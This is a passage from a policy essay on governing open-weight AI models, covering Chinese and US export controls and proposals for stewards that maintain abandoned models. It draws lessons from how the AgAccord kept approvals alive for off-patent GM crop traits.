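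China's government may restrict releases too. According to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that included barring public release. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which CNAS published that month, describes the draft controls as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights.

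China's draft AI export controls would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights could be downloaded while the proposal was pending, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) expected China to let developers publish basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

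Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems and hand leadership in open models to other countries. Hedlin notes that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. The Manhattan Institute would instead reward American companies for publishing tested weights. But American safeguard duties would put domestic companies at less of a disadvantage if Chinese developers also test and withhold models.

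The safety argument depends on what a government can do after a mistake. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality. The order hurt people who relied on the models, but it could take effect, unlike an order to withdraw downloaded weights.

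So far, duties and legal risk have mostly affected when, where and on what terms developers release open-weight models. There is much less evidence that they have stopped releases altogether, though developers seldom announce the models they decide not to publish. Özcan and colleagues propose making openness depend on demonstrated safety, which would put the main burden on the most capable models. This would have little effect on a student adapting a small model, but a company that needs to run the very best model on its own computers could lose a lot.

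### When the patent on a trait expires

A company that earns royalties from a GM trait has a reason to keep the trait approved. The European Union, for example, approves GM food and feed for ten years at a time, so somebody has to apply for renewal. Once the patent expires, competitors can sell the trait and the royalties end, but farmers may keep growing it for years. If a foreign approval then lapses, importers may reject the grain, as China did with American maize containing Syngenta's Viptera trait, which it had not yet approved.

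The first major test was Monsanto's original Roundup Ready soybean, which survives spraying with the weedkiller glyphosate. It came off patent in March 2015, according to Seed World (2015). The trade associations BIO and the American Seed Trade Association had prepared the AgAccord, a pair of contracts that are voluntary to sign but binding once signed. The first, the Generic Event Marketability and Access Agreement (GEMAA), took effect in November 2012. An "event" is one particular insertion of a gene into a plant. Agri-Pulse's *The Biotechnology Accord Agreement is now effective* (2012) lists the five founding signatories as BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont Pioneer and Monsanto. Three farm groups had joined by March 2013.

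Under GEMAA, a patent holder gives three years' notice before its last patent on a trait expires and lets others use the trait afterwards. It also states whether it will maintain the approvals alone, share the work or give it up. If it wants to share the work or give it up, companies that sell the trait can take it on individually or as a group. Signatories that sell the trait after the patent expires share the continuing costs (Washington Legal Foundation, 2012). They must also belong to the industry's stewardship programme or have a comparable one.

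A newcomer needs the safety studies as well as the seed, because regulators may ask for them again when an approval is up for renewal. The second contract, the Data Use and Compensation Agreement (DUCA), gives signatories access to the originator's studies in return for payment. Generic drug makers have it easier because, since 1984, American law has let them rely on the original maker's safety evidence. Schonenberg (2014) discusses the AgAccord alongside that law.

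Monsanto promised to maintain foreign approvals for the first Roundup Ready soybean until 2021. The University of Arkansas released a variety with the trait for the 2015 season, and farmers could save its seed without paying Monsanto. For a few years, growers could therefore reuse the seed while Monsanto maintained the approvals. This is encouraging, but it was an easy test because Monsanto still had a large soybean business to protect and many growers were moving to its newer, patented traits.

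A campaign group criticised the AgAccord as a way for the seed giants to preserve their monopoly, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Expiring GMO Patents Raise Regulatory Issues; Private Sector Takes Measures* (2013). The criticism has some force, since the companies wrote the terms on which competitors could obtain their data, though nobody could have used that data without their consent anyway. *Off-Patent Transgenic Events* still found regulation so demanding that a viable generic industry was "virtually impossible". The AgAccord made someone responsible for maintaining approvals, but few newcomers could afford to take on the work.

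The AgAccord also depends on a few large sellers. Farmers who save old Roundup Ready soybeans and seed companies that refuse to sign benefit from the approvals without helping to pay for them. The signatories can tolerate this as long as they sell enough seed. When sales of an old trait dwindle, the remaining sellers have less reason to pay, even if some farmers still grow it.

### Who looks after an abandoned model?

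Open-weight models can outlast their originator's interest in them too. In August 2024, Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a very popular image model. Other users still had the weights, and a group with no connection to Runway put up a copy. People could still use and modify the model, but Runway no longer had a page for it where it could post a warning.

Stanford researchers reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B, the collection of image links from which this model's training data came, included links to child sexual abuse images. LAION, the organisation behind the collection, published a cleaned version in August 2024, but cleaning the list does not change a model already trained on it. Someone would have to train a replacement and persuade people to switch, and offenders would have no reason to switch.

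A steward for abandoned models could not repair the copies people already hold, but it could retest a model when researchers find a new way to attack it, warn the companies that use it, and publish a corrected version where that is affordable. The steward would need the originator's test results and, for some repairs, the training data. A law or licence could require originators to deposit these before release, because a bankrupt start-up may have nobody left to hand them over. The deposit would have to be confidential, since a detailed record of a model's most dangerous abilities would also help attackers.

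Industry has paid for similar maintenance in software. OpenSSL encrypts much of the traffic on the internet, but in 2014 it had only a handful of developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. That April, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from servers. Within weeks, large technology companies had pledged $3.9 million over three years to OpenSSL and other neglected projects, through a programme run by the non-profit Linux Foundation. So companies will share the cost of maintaining something they all depend on, but in this case they did so only after Heartbleed. A model used mainly by hobbyists might never attract such support.

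A public steward could look after models that no company needs. A body like the UK AI Security Institute could keep testing widely used models after their originators leave. But public funding can also end. The US Agency for International Development, which had supported Bt brinjal for years, stopped running aid programmes in July 2025, so any stewardship it was still paying for needed another funder. An endowment or a fee that originators pay at release would make a model steward's funding more secure, although a large fee would discourage small developers from publishing their models.

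The AgAccord had an advantage that a model steward would lack, because exporters need current approvals to sell their grain and a seed company that lets approvals lapse risks losing customers. No similar requirement stops people from running a neglected model. Hospitals, banks and government agencies could create one by refusing to buy products built on models without an active steward. This would put commercial pressure on companies that adapt models for sale, while leaving students and researchers free to experiment with old ones. It would not affect someone who chooses an abandoned model because its safeguards are easy to remove.
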